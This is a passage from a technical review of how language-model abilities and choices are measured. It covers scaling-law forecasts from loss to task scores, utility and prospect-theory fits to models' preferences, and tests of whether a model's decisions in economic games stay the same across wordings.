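Some developers get more ability from the same compute, so each model family has its own efficiency, but all families share the second formula. That formula closely resembles an item response theory model with several abilities. The approach relies on public benchmark scores having only a few underlying dimensions, as Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found.

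The method covers a much wider range of abilities than most research groups could afford to train. But the developer has to assume that benchmark scores will be related in a new model as they were in the old ones. Contaminated benchmarks would violate this assumption, and so would a training method that improves one skill without the others. The method can also supplement an ordinary scaling law. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, the developers of Delphi, an open series of research models, combined the two to forecast scores in general knowledge, programming and school mathematics.

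### How often task scores follow a simple trend

Lourie, Hu and Cho asked how common predictable task scores are. They took their main data from Gadre and colleagues, who had trained language models of many sizes on several public collections of text and tested them on 46 tasks. For each task, they plotted the score against the loss and checked whether it followed a formula such as

score = a · e^(cL) + b

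This is a straight line once the loss is transformed. Of the 46 tasks, 18 (39%) counted as close fits. On the others, scores fell with scale, changed direction, were too noisy, showed no trend, or rose suddenly along an S-shaped curve.

The 39% figure depends on some judgment. Lourie, Hu and Cho sorted the plots into categories without stating a numerical cutoff. They counted tasks with S-shaped curves as failures because such a curve is hard to extrapolate from its flat part, although the logistic curve in the usual two-step method has the same shape. A task without a trend might also develop one in larger models. The result is therefore a reason for caution about forecasts from small models on commonly used tasks, but it doesn't show how many abilities are unpredictable in principle.

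Changing the text used to measure loss also altered the trends. To compare models trained on different text, researchers have to measure every model's loss on the same text. When Lourie, Hu and Cho used C4, a collection of web pages, models trained on C4 and models trained on a more varied collection called RedPajama followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. When they used computer code instead, the C4 models seemed to score higher at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, switching the text used to measure loss reversed which training collection looked better. RedPajama contains code, which probably lowers its models' loss on code without making them better at conversation.

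They also compared ten tasks with results from another research group that had used some of the same training text. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction with scale in one group's results and followed a clean curve in the other's. The two groups had used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second group's models showed no trend, apparently because their losses covered too narrow a range. A developer therefore cannot assume that a published trend will hold in a different setup, even for the same task.

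### Equal loss and equal ability

The relationship between loss on the training text and loss on test tasks seems to hold despite these problems. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) varied one feature of training at a time and found that model size, context length and optimizer settings had no effect on this relationship. Architecture had little effect, while the training data had a large effect.

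Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, build a method on this finding. They argue that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they have the same loss, whatever their size or design. As an illustration, they show that scores on each multiple-choice task fall along one curve, with some noise, for models of different sizes and architectures.

This is compatible with the 39% result, since some of the curves are irregular or even change direction. A developer who has trained a small model to a loss of 2.3 knows roughly how another model with the same loss on the same data will score, but not how a model with a loss of 2.0 will score. The correspondence therefore helps developers choose between model designs, because a design that reaches every loss with less compute also reaches every ability with less compute, including abilities that nobody has predicted.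 It does not help them choose between training datasets, because changing the data changes the curves.

The same work explains why earlier researchers found scaling laws unreliable in small models. Small models are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model. In models of 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. With 4 or 16 settings tried at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 64, a scaling law was recognizable, and with 256 it was accurate enough to predict the loss of a model of 268 million parameters from models of 4 to 34 million.

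### Forecasts without a fixed formula

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) replace the formula with a small neural network called NeuNeu. They trained it on the histories of 144 training runs, each tested repeatedly on 66 tasks. NeuNeu predicts the accuracies in the last 80% of a new run from the accuracies in the first 20% and the probabilities that the unfinished model assigns to individual tokens of a test text.

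NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a logistic curve from loss to accuracy, even though Hu and colleagues gave the logistic curve the true future loss, which a forecaster would have to estimate. NeuNeu correctly predicted which of two runs would finish with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curve. It was also about as accurate on unfamiliar tasks as on familiar ones. On unfamiliar model families, including one with a different architecture, the logistic curve's error was about four times its error on repeats of familiar runs, and NeuNeu's error was still much lower than the logistic curve's.

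This seems to contradict Andrews and colleagues, whose flexible algorithms transferred worse than economic formulas. The difference may arise because NeuNeu receives the new run's early scores, whereas the logistic curve takes only the loss from the new run and everything else from old runs. A version of NeuNeu given only the early scores achieved about 90% of the reduction in error. But having early scores is not enough, because a general-purpose network for extending learning curves also received them and did no better than the logistic curve. A logistic curve refitted to the start of each run would have been a fairer comparison.

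NeuNeu also has a narrower use, because it requires a run that is already one-fifth complete. A developer cannot use it to decide whether to begin a run hundreds of times larger than any before. Its 19.5 million internal parameters are also hard to interpret, whereas the logistic curve has only four: the lowest and highest scores, the loss at the midpoint and the steepness. A developer can use these to work out what loss a target score requires, or to notice that the fitted maximum is an implausible 60%. NeuNeu does produce a range with each forecast, and its 80% ranges contained 77.6% of the actual scores, but it provides no explanation of a forecast that a developer could check. Hu and colleagues suggest that studying what the network has learned could lead to better formulas.

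### Whether scaling laws extrapolate best

Scaling laws arguably extrapolate better than any other formulas fitted to language models. Before training its largest model, the Delphi team published a forecast of the model's loss based on runs with 1/300 of the compute. The result was within 0.2% of the forecast. The refitted Chinchilla formula implies that, for a model of that size, 300 times the compute lowers the loss by about 16%, so the error was roughly 1% of the predicted change. Marin, the open project to which Delphi belongs, also made an advance forecast for a model with 129 billion parameters that uses only 16 billion at a time. It forecast a loss of 2.252, and the actual loss was lower, as Percy Liang (2026) reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*. No other type of formula discussed so far has passed a test this far beyond the data used to fit it.

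The usual explanation for why scaling laws extrapolate well is that they are fitted over a wide range of scales, with a fixed recipe and a smooth metric. But even a wide range of compute may provide little information about the floor. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, several independent fits, each based on 128 runs per model size, agreed closely near the data but diverged farther out because their estimates of the floor differed. The same problem affected a comparison of two placements for a component that stabilizes training. With a separate floor for each design, one seemed likely to win eventually, but with a shared floor the other stayed ahead. Delphi's runs were also among the four sets in which Mlodozeniec and Frei found equally good fits that disagreed about compute by a factor of at least 14. Delphi's accurate forecast shows that the team chose a good curve, but other curves that matched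 the small runs might have missed.

Choshen, Zhang and Andreas note in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* that a scaling law normally requires models with the same architecture and training data. This requirement is realistic for one developer planning one large run, but not for a forecast about a competitor or about systems several years away, because developers keep changing their data and methods. Most released systems are also trained further after they have learned to predict text, and a scaling law fitted to the first stage does not cover the later ones.

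Loss is a smooth metric because it averages over a very large number of tokens, so faster gains on some kinds of text blend with slower progress on others. Measurements of a single ability are not averaged in this way. An evaluator with a loss forecast accurate to 0.2% could still not know whether the next model will be able to carry out a cyberattack, because no model trained on the same data has yet reached that loss.

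## Utility, risk and noise: models of choice

Loss and accuracy measure what a language model can do, but many of its decisions, such as which hotel room to book or whether to take a gamble, have no right answer. Models of choice are designed for such decisions.

### Value plus noise

Random utility theory, which economists developed for human consumers, splits the utility of an option into a systematic part V and an error ε:

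U = V + ε

The chooser takes the option with the higher U. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) applies this framework to purchases that language models make for users. For a language model, the error can come from the random sampling of answers, the wording of the prompt or features the researcher left out.

The assumed shape of the noise determines the formula. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the difference between two errors follows a logistic distribution. The result is the logit model:

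P(A over B) = σ(V_A − V_B)

If the errors are normally distributed, the result is the Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone:

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Here μ is an option's average utility, s² is its variance, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The logistic and normal curves have nearly the same shape, so they usually fit choice data about equally well. The more important difference is that this Thurstonian formula gives each option its own variance.

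### From pairs of outcomes to a scale

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted the Thurstonian model to language models' choices among 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. Each prompt described two events, and the language model could answer only "A" or "B" to say which it would prefer. The researchers usually repeated each prompt ten times, swapped the order of the options and pooled the answers.

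Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they asked about only some of the pairs. They first compared each outcome with the same number of randomly chosen others and fitted the model to the answers. They then repeatedly asked about new pairs whose fitted utilities were close and whose outcomes had been compared few times, refitting the model after each round. Adaptive tests similarly use earlier answers to choose the next questions.

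Suppose a language model prefers a horse to a kayak 69% of the time, and a fall in poverty to a horse 84% of the time. If every variance is 0.5, the denominator is 1, and these shares correspond to utility gaps of 0.5 and 1.0. With the kayak at utility 0, the horse is at 0.5 and the fall in poverty at 1.5, so the language model should prefer the fall in poverty to the kayak with probability Φ(1.5), or 93%. If it does so only 70% of the time, no set of utilities with these variances matches all three pairs. The maximum-likelihood fit is then a compromise that predicts 58%, 74% and 80% for the three pairs, in the order above.

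Giving each outcome its own variance could remove even this misfit. With three outcomes, the model has three means and three variances, which leaves four free numbers to match only three shares once the zero point and the unit are fixed. But no variances can produce a cycle, in which the horse usually beats the kayak, the fall in poverty usually beats the horse, and the kayak usually beats the fall in poverty. With 500 outcomes, the model has 998 free numbers for up to 124,750 pairs, so flexibility alone is much less likely to produce a good fit.

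Mazeika and colleagues also turned utilities into exchange rates. They fitted U(N) = a·ln(N) + b to the utilities of outcomes that involve N units of something, such as lives in a given country, then looked for quantities of different things with equal utility. By this measure, roughly ten lives in the United States had the same utility for GPT-4o as one in Japan.

A mild preference can produce a large exchange rate of this kind. Suppose a is 0.25 for two countries and their curves are 0.576 apart. With the variances used above, the language model would choose one life in the favored country over one in the other 72% of the time. The exchange rate would still be e^(0.576/0.25), or ten to one, because utility rises slowly with the number of lives.

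### Willingness to pay

A ratio of coefficients is easier to interpret when one of the attributes is money. In their hotel study, Reusens and colleagues gave each language model 240 pairs of rooms that differed in price, view, floor, cancellation terms and extras such as access to a club with breakfast and evening cocktails. Because they divided each attribute by its standard deviation before fitting, the ratio has to be converted back into money:

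willingness to pay = (club coefficient / size of price coefficient) × (standard deviation of price / standard deviation of club access)

The two standard deviations are about 566 Hong Kong dollars and 0.5. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the result is 9.94 / 13.25 × 566 / 0.5, or about HK$849.

| | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Club coefficient | 1.94 | 3.72 | 9.94 |
| Price coefficient | −1.17 | −3.12 | −13.25 |
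| Willingness to pay for the club | HK$1,874 | HK$1,349 | HK$849 |
| Pseudo-R² | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

The pseudo-R² measures how much the formula improves the log-likelihood over a baseline that ignores the options' features, and a value of 1 means perfect prediction. Gemini's club coefficient is five times Llama's, but Gemini's willingness to pay is less than half of Llama's. Less noise makes all of a model's coefficients larger, but this effect cancels out in willingness to pay because it is one coefficient divided by another.

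Human guests in an earlier study would have paid about HK$437 for the club. The estimate for Llama was much higher, at HK$1,874, partly because of the prompt. It fell to HK$864 when the researchers removed the words about breakfast and cocktails. The higher estimate is also an extrapolation. Prices ran from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 and so differed by at most HK$1,600, which means no choice could show directly that the club was worth more than that. The estimate assumes that utility keeps falling in a straight line as the price rises.

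The ratio becomes unreliable when price hardly affects the choice. When the prompt described a business traveler whose company was paying, Gemini's willingness to pay for the club was estimated at HK$92,562. Adding three past choices of the more expensive room made the price coefficient positive, so the ratio was no longer meaningful. For a student on a tight budget, Gemini always took the cheaper room, so the coefficients had no finite estimate. Four smaller language models were a problem even when no traveler was described, because the formula barely explained their choices, they strongly tended to pick the first room, or they seemed to prefer higher prices.

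### The parameters of prospect theory

Gambles require a way to combine amounts with probabilities. Prospect theory does this with a value function and a probability-weighting function:

v(x) = x^r for gains, and −λ(−x)^r for losses

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

For a gamble with one gain and one loss, utility is the sum of each outcome's value times its probability weight. The curvature r sets how fast additional money loses value. Loss aversion, λ, is how heavily a loss counts relative to an equal gain. The weighting parameter γ sets how much probabilities are distorted, with 1 meaning no distortion. In a human study that later work uses as a benchmark, r was 0.67, λ was 2.63 and γ was 0.685. With that γ, a 10% chance counts as 17% and a 90% chance as 77%.

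A coin flip that wins $30 or loses $21 pays $4.50 on average. With the human parameter values, its utility is 0.45 × (9.8 − 20.2), or about −4.7, so declining has the higher utility. With λ = 1, the flip's utility would be about +0.9.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, estimated these parameters for seven language models. They used 35 pairs of gambles from the human study and asked about each pair 256 times. To get intuitive answers, they prevented the models from reasoning at length or told them not to calculate expected values.

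| | r | λ | γ | Average error | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.43 | 0.01 | 3.65 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.50 | 1.91 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.60 | 1.21 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.45 | 4.00 | 2.89 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

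Wang and colleagues call a fit reliable if the predicted choice shares are off by at most 0.20 on average and the pseudo-R² is at least 0.10. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B fail both tests, and the other five pass. The second test partly measures how random the choices are. If an agent chose one option 60% of the time and the formula predicted exactly that, the pseudo-R² would be only 0.03.

Passing does not guarantee meaningful parameters either. Several estimates of λ are exactly 0.01 or 4, and the confidence intervals never go beyond those values, so they are evidently the limits of the search. GPT-5-Mini's estimate of 4 therefore suggests strong loss aversion but doesn't show how strong it is. The curvature estimates are also hard to interpret, because the formula has no separate parameter for noise. A lower r shrinks the differences in utility and makes the predicted choices more random,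 so some of the apparent risk aversion may just be inconsistency.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the percentages with phrases. To match a phrase to a percentage for a given language model, they offered the model a choice between a stated chance of $100 and, for example, a "highly likely" $100, and found the percentage at which it chose each option half the time. They put the phrases into one or both options and refitted the parameters for the five open models in the table.

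Curvature usually changed little, but loss aversion (λ) and probability weighting (γ) changed more. For Qwen2.5 32B, λ was 1.21 with numbers and between 0.95 and 2.01 with phrases. For Qwen2.5 14B, γ rose from 0.90 to 1.74 when both options used phrases. Qwen2.5 7B's λ moved from the lower limit of the search range to the upper limit, but in two of the four rounds the formula explained nothing and the interval for λ covered the whole range. Llama's average error fell from 0.33 to 0.16 with phrases in both options, so the fit did not always get worse.

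Some of these shifts may come from a change in the odds. For Qwen2.5 32B, the phrases "somewhat likely" and "almost certain" replaced 10% and 90%, but their measured values were 46% and 97.5%, or 32% and 68% when rescaled to add up to 100%. The refit used the rescaled values, but the gamble was no longer the original one.

### A loss aversion of 1,000

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 language models and training checkpoints with 360 people on three pairs of gambles, such as an 80% chance of 5,000 against a sure 3,500. The study presented each pair once as gains and once as losses. It also varied the order of the options, the request for an explanation, and whether the prompt stated the odds or listed past payoffs.

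The language models fell into two groups. The choices of leading reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that always maximizes the expected payoff. The choices of leading conversational models correlated at less than 0.5 with the agent's, and were much more sensitive to the order of the options and to whether the prompt described gains or losses. People's choices correlated at only 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to make choices that don't maximize the expected payoff. Comparisons of related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference between the two groups of models.

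The fitted parameters are less informative. In the standard version of prospect theory, with an added parameter β for how sharply choices respond to utility, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and three open reasoning models all have λ = 1,000 and β = 1,000 when the prompt states the odds. These values are the upper limit of the search, because Ge and colleagues restricted every parameter to between 0.01 and 1,000.

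Taken literally, λ = 1,000 would mean that losing a dollar counts a thousand times as much as gaining one. The data cannot establish this, because every pair offers only gains or only losses. In a choice between losses, λ multiplies the value of both options, so the logit depends on β and λ only through their product. If the two values differ by 0.1 before this multiplication and β = 1,000, the logit is 100 when λ = 1 and 100,000 when λ = 1,000, and the choice is practically certain in both cases.

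When a language model always makes the same choice, raising λ therefore improves the fit very little or not at all, and the search may stop at the largest value it allows. Estimating ability from a perfect test score has the same problem. A λ of 1,000 can mean that choices between losses were almost perfectly consistent, but it doesn't measure how the language model weighs losses against gains. Measuring that requires gambles that contain both, like the coin flip above.

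Ge and colleagues point out this problem and prefer a version without λ, which has one sharpness parameter for gains and another for losses. For GPT-5.1, these are 1,000 and 802, and the paper treats their ratio, 0.8, as a stand-in for loss aversion. The two versions fit the same choices almost equally well, but the one with λ gives a loss aversion of 1,000.

Curvature is also uncertain. In the preferred version, GPT-5.1's r is 0.87, which is outside its own 95% interval of 1.28 to 1.35. That interval comes from refitting the formula to simulated choices. For the human participants, r is 0.04 in the standard version, which implies extreme risk aversion, and 0.87 in the preferred one, even though both versions have a mean squared error of 0.004. The division into two groups is more reliable because it comes directly from the choices.

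### A model that neither theory describes

*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) maps a language model's choices without assuming a utility formula. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct made 3,000 choices between gambles with payouts of $0, $50 and $100. After each choice, the chosen gamble stayed and a new random one replaced the other. Gambles that the language model favors stay longer, so the record shows which combinations of probabilities it prefers.

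Expected utility is a weighted sum of the probabilities, so it predicts that equally attractive gambles lie on straight, parallel lines on a triangular map of all possible gambles. Cumulative prospect theory, a later version of prospect theory, predicts curves that fan out. Gemma's map resembled neither, but Zhu and colleagues compared the maps by eye and used only one set of parameter values for prospect theory, so refitting those values might have produced a closer match. The result also covers only one fairly small language model.

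### Whether a coherent fit reveals preferences

Mazeika and colleagues argue that language models have real value systems, because the models' answers are largely consistent even though they answered each question independently. In the largest of the 23 models tested, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of options formed a preference cycle, whereas random answers would produce cycles in 25% of them. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices better in larger models. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, utilities stayed similar when the researchers changed the language, punctuation, phrasing or option labels.

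The order of the options affects some choices, which critics can raise as an objection. On some pairs of outcomes, GPT-4o chose "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored "B". Mazeika and colleagues reply that this is how a language model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, which greatly improved predictions of held-out choices.

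The improvement shows that averaging is useful, but a bias toward one position would also explain it. Suppose the language model mildly prefers one outcome, with a logit of 0.5 for choosing it, and that listing this outcome first adds 2 to the logit while listing it second subtracts 2. The model will choose the preferred outcome 92% of the time when it is listed first and 18% when it is listed second. The average is 55%, which is close to indifference, compared with 62% without the bias. A strong preference would outweigh the bias, so in both accounts order matters mainly for close pairs. Allowing "no preference" as an answer would be a more direct test.

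A single scale can also hide disagreement between formats. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) pools choices across several prompt wordings, both option orders and randomly chosen letter labels, and reports that several rankings predict these choices better than one. If a language model ranked three outcomes one way in half the prompts and the opposite way in the other half, every pair would split 50–50. A Thurstonian fit would then show indifference, even though the language model had a firm ranking in each half.

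The philosophical objection is that some utility function can represent any finite set of choices without ties or cycles, so finding one shows little. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, therefore tested whether the preferences extend sensibly to new cases. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, and compared all seven versions with 30 other statements. If a language model's values are coherent, making an outcome better should never make the model choose it less often.

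| GPT-5.4 version | Curves without a reversal, no reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size, but the largest model was less coherent than the middle one. A single small dip among the seven versions of an outcome counts as a failure, so Ajayi and colleagues add two measures of the overall trend, which help to show what kind of failure a reversal is. However, a flat line passes the test, so a language model that always answered "A" would choose every version half the time and get a perfect score. Still, the reversals are too common to ignore. They are compatible with the low rate of cycles because ranking a kayak against an asteroid impact is easy, while ranking seven versions of one outcome requires much finer distinctions.

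Even if a utility scale were perfectly coherent, it would be unclear whose preferences it describes. Mazeika and colleagues applied the same procedure to a language model playing various politicians. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.13 for Sanders and Donald Trump. One language model can therefore produce very different utility scales depending on the role in the prompt. The scale measured without an assigned role may likewise describe the assistant character that the developer trained, although that is the character most users deal with.

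Evidence from the models' internal activity partly answers the objection that the utilities only summarize answers. In larger models, Mazeika and colleagues could predict preferences from the internal activity that each outcome produced almost as accurately as from the fitted utilities. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it to choose. Zhu and colleagues found a direction in Gemma's internal activity that tracked its preferences among gambles. Adding or subtracting this direction made Gemma choose risky options more or less often, and changed how dangerous it rated activities such as bungee jumping. Gemma's choices thus depend partly on an internal state related to risk, even though neither standard theory described their pattern.

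## The same decision in different words

Question parameters shifted when Dhar and colleagues translated the questions, and the weights in a choice model can shift when only the wording changes. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had language models choose between investment portfolios and fitted a random utility model with

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

where μ is a portfolio's expected return in percent, σ is its standard deviation and β is the aversion to risk. For Ministral 3 8B, a small open model, the fit had an R² of 0.90 when full sentences described the portfolios and 0.94 when a compact list did. But β was 0.0114 with the sentences and 0.0043 with the list. Suppose the choice is between a return of 12 with a standard deviation of 35 and a return of 5 with a standard deviation of 10. The first fit predicts that the model will take the riskier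 portfolio 33% of the time, and the second predicts 55%. Both fits are good, but neither can replace the other.

### Payoffs and presentation

Dong and colleagues call the missing property behavioral portability. They divide every prompt into payoff-relevant features, x, and presentation, z. In the ultimatum game, x includes the sum of money, the permitted offers and the consequences of acceptance and rejection, while z includes the players' names and the surrounding story. Behavior is portable across a set of prompts if it depends on them only through x:

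P(action | x, z) = P(action | x)

A weaker version requires this only of some summary of behavior, such as the average offer.

Prompt robustness is narrower than portability, because it concerns only whether answers stay the same when the wording changes, not the whole relationship between x and behavior. Suppose a language model offers 40% of $100,000 under either of two wordings, but offers 40% of $200,000 under one and 20% under the other. A robustness check at $100,000 would not detect the difference at $200,000.

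In ordinary generalization, unlike portability, the analyst chooses the formula's inputs. The tone of an applicant's letter cannot affect a credit-scoring formula that takes only income and debt. An evaluator has to present a decision to a language model in some wording, and so must test whether the wording affects the model's choice.

A model's behavior can be portable without being good, as when it always offers nothing. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, illustrate this with cooperation rates read from the charts of a 2024 study. GPT-3.5 seemed stable mainly because it seldom cooperated under either of two framings. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, GPT-4 never cooperated when the prompt described a business meeting, but cooperated 99% of the time when it described a conversation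 between friends.

### Why an aligned model would be portable

Dong and colleagues argue that a language model aligned with an evaluator, the person whose interests it should serve, must be portable. They assume that the evaluator's payoff depends on the action and on x, but not on z, and that for each x, exactly one probability distribution over actions is best for the evaluator. They define an aligned model as one that chooses the best distribution for every prompt. Two prompts with the same x have the same best distribution, so an aligned model must behave identically on both. A model that behaves differently on them serves the evaluator less well than it could on at least one.

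The assumption that there is a single best distribution is a strong one. If two actions are equally good, a model can choose one under the first wording and the other under the second without making the evaluator worse off. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion would then need a tie-breaking rule that ignores the wording. Such ties are probably common. For example, a user might be equally happy with any charitable gift between $100 and $200.

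If every mixture of actions is allowed, the assumption also has the odd consequence that a model counts as misaligned whenever it gives varying answers to one fixed prompt. The expected payoff of a mixture is an average of the payoffs of its actions, so a unique best distribution must put all its probability on one action.

Some decisions have a known best action. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so no strategy beats bidding what the item is worth to you. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) presented an auction with this payment rule in two formats. When Gemma 3 27B had to name a single sealed bid, it bid $5.30 below its value on average, with values between $0 and $49. When the price rose in steps and Gemma only had to choose whether to stay in, the average shortfall was $0.30. The low sealed bids were mistakes rather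 than differences in taste, because the best strategy in both formats was to bid up to the item's value.

The assumption that presentation carries no relevant information is harder to defend in social games. The other player in Dong and colleagues' basic ultimatum prompt is an anonymous participant, but in the rewritten versions it is a collaborator "who was also involved in the work", and the money may be a research grant or the advance for a co-authored book. Most people would think that a co-author has a claim to the advance, so a fair-minded evaluator would favor a larger offer. Even a selfish evaluator might, since a co-author is probably more likely to reject a low one.

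Ignoring the presentation can also be a mistake in coordination games, where two players must choose the same option without communicating. Random choice would succeed half the time, but in *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theoretic tests, language models succeeded 85% of the time, probably because one option stood out in the description.

Before running a test, evaluators therefore need to decide which changes should affect the model's decision. *A Framework for Context Enrichment and Selective Robustness in LLM Social Agents* (Greiche, Rabbany and Puelma Touzel, 2026) proposes a test that does this. A language model plays a hospital manager who can transfer emergency supplies to another hospital or keep them. In one version a regional arrangement covers both hospitals, and in the other each has its own local arrangement. The numerical payoffs are identical, but the researchers expected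 more transfers under the regional arrangement. They also presented each version in four formats, which should make no difference.

When the prompt explained how the arrangement applied to the decision, GPT-5.6 Sol responded strongly to the arrangement and only weakly to the format. GPT-5.6 Terra responded strongly to both. In one local condition, Terra transferred the supplies with probability 89.9% in one format and at most 0.9% in the other three. The researchers wanted Sol's response to the arrangement, but an evaluator who counted only the payoffs as relevant would record it as a failure of portability. The test covers one scenario, and no outside raters checked that the four formats meant the same thing.

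### The seven-game experiment

Dong and colleagues measured portability in seven standard economic games, drawing the payoffs at random for each trial. In the trust game, for example, the player holds between $1,000 and $10,000 and can send some of it to a partner. The amount sent is multiplied by two to four, and the partner may return a share. The researchers prepared 40 alternative wordings of each game, most written by ChatGPT. They gave the games to GPT-4.1-nano, Gemma-3-12B and two sizes of Llama 3.1, with and without instructions to reason step by step, and collected about 1.9 million answers.

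For each game and language model, the researchers picked some wordings as sources and another as the target. They fitted one linear regression to the pooled source data and another to 70% of the target data, both predicting the action from x. They then used each regression to predict the remaining 30% of the target answers. They repeated this for many random choices of sources and target.

To compare the two sets of predictions, they used total variation distance. They sorted the predictions into up to 20 bins and counted how often each bin occurred together with each actual answer. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of frequencies. Here is a made-up example with two bins and two possible offers:

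| Predicted offer | Actual offer | Source fit | Target fit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| high | low | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| low | high | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| high | high | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The differences add up to 0.60, and the distance is half that, 0.30. Under any rule that scores each pair of prediction and answer between 0 and 1, the average scores of the two fits differ by at most 0.30. The share of correct predictions differs by the full 0.30, with 0.50 for the source fit and 0.80 for the target fit, while the share of low predictions differs by only 0.10.

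### What the distances were

Across the four language models and seven games, the mean distance was 0.349.

| Game | What the model decides | Mean distance | Change with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery choice | which of two gambles to take | 0.052 | −0.048 |
| Beauty contest | a number, aiming at a multiple of the group's average | about 0.20 | −0.010 |
| Normal form | one of two moves, given a payoff table | about 0.20 | −0.265 |
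| Public goods | how much to pay into a shared pool | 0.464 | −0.067 |
| Ultimatum | how much to offer | 0.480 | +0.093 |
| Dictator | how much to give away | 0.525 | +0.012 |
| Trust | how much to send to a partner | 0.525 | −0.044 |

Size did not help within the Llama family, where the 70-billion-parameter model had a mean distance of 0.328 and the 8-billion-parameter model 0.308. Step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought) lowered the overall mean from 0.373 to 0.326, but its effect depended on the game. For Gemma, it lowered the distance by 0.611 in the normal-form games and raised it by 0.121 in the dictator game. This may be because the written reasoning was mostly about strategy in the normal-form games and mostly about fairness in the ultimatum game. Strategy depends on the payoff table, whereas the story can change what seems fair.

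Dong and colleagues also tried the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on three games. Its distances were 0.049 for lotteries (compared with 0.025 for the best other model), 0.129 for the beauty contest (compared with 0.161) and 0.049 for normal-form games (compared with 0.031). It was close to the best in all three, but these were the three most portable games, and how it would behave in the dictator or trust game is unknown.

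Despite the mean distance of 0.349, a fit from other wordings (the source fit) predicted the next answer almost as well, on average, as a fit to the target wording. Without reasoning, the source fit's error was about 3% larger than the target fit's, and with reasoning about 1% larger. The largest average gap for any game was under 4%, in the ultimatum game. In a separate analysis, adding the wording as a predictor raised the explained share of the variation in answers by 7.6 percentage points without reasoning and 3.4 points with it.

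The distances are also hard to compare between games. Suppose the predictions are spread evenly over 20 bins, each covering 5% of the range, and the two fits differ everywhere by 1% of the range. A fifth of the predictions will then fall into different bins. In the dictator game, where offers can be any whole number of dollars and may nearly all be different, these moves do not cancel, and the distance is about 0.20. In a lottery choice there are only two possible answers, so each bin gains about as many predictions as it loses, and the distance is at most 0.02. Part of the gap between the lotteries and the social games could therefore come from the measure.

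Dong and colleagues do not report the distance between fits to two separate samples of the same wording, which would show how much of the total distance is noise. The normal-form games are the most convincing case of poor portability, because their distance was about 0.33 without reasoning even though they have only two possible answers. Without reasoning, the wording also explained an extra 18 percentage points of the variation in these games. With reasoning, the distance fell to about 0.07 and the extra variation explained fell to 2 points.

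### Whether a straight line is too crude

Language models may not choose offers by a linear formula, but that alone would not explain the failures across wordings. Suppose a model offers half of any sum up to $100,000 and a flat $50,000 above that. A straight line fits this rule badly. But if the model follows the same rule under every wording, and the sums come from the same range, then with enough data the best-fitting line will be the same under every wording. A crude formula can, however, hide a real difference between wordings.

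Dong and colleagues also repeated the analysis with more flexible methods. The mean distance was 0.372 with a cubic polynomial, 0.472 and 0.494 with two versions of boosted decision trees, and 0.611 with a random forest. They suggest that flexible methods detect differences that a straight line misses. Noise could also explain the results, since flexible methods vary more from one training sample to the next. The prediction errors fit noise better, because the source fits were only about 2% worse than the target fits under every method, including the straight line. Either way, the linear formula did not cause the failures.

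### Newer models

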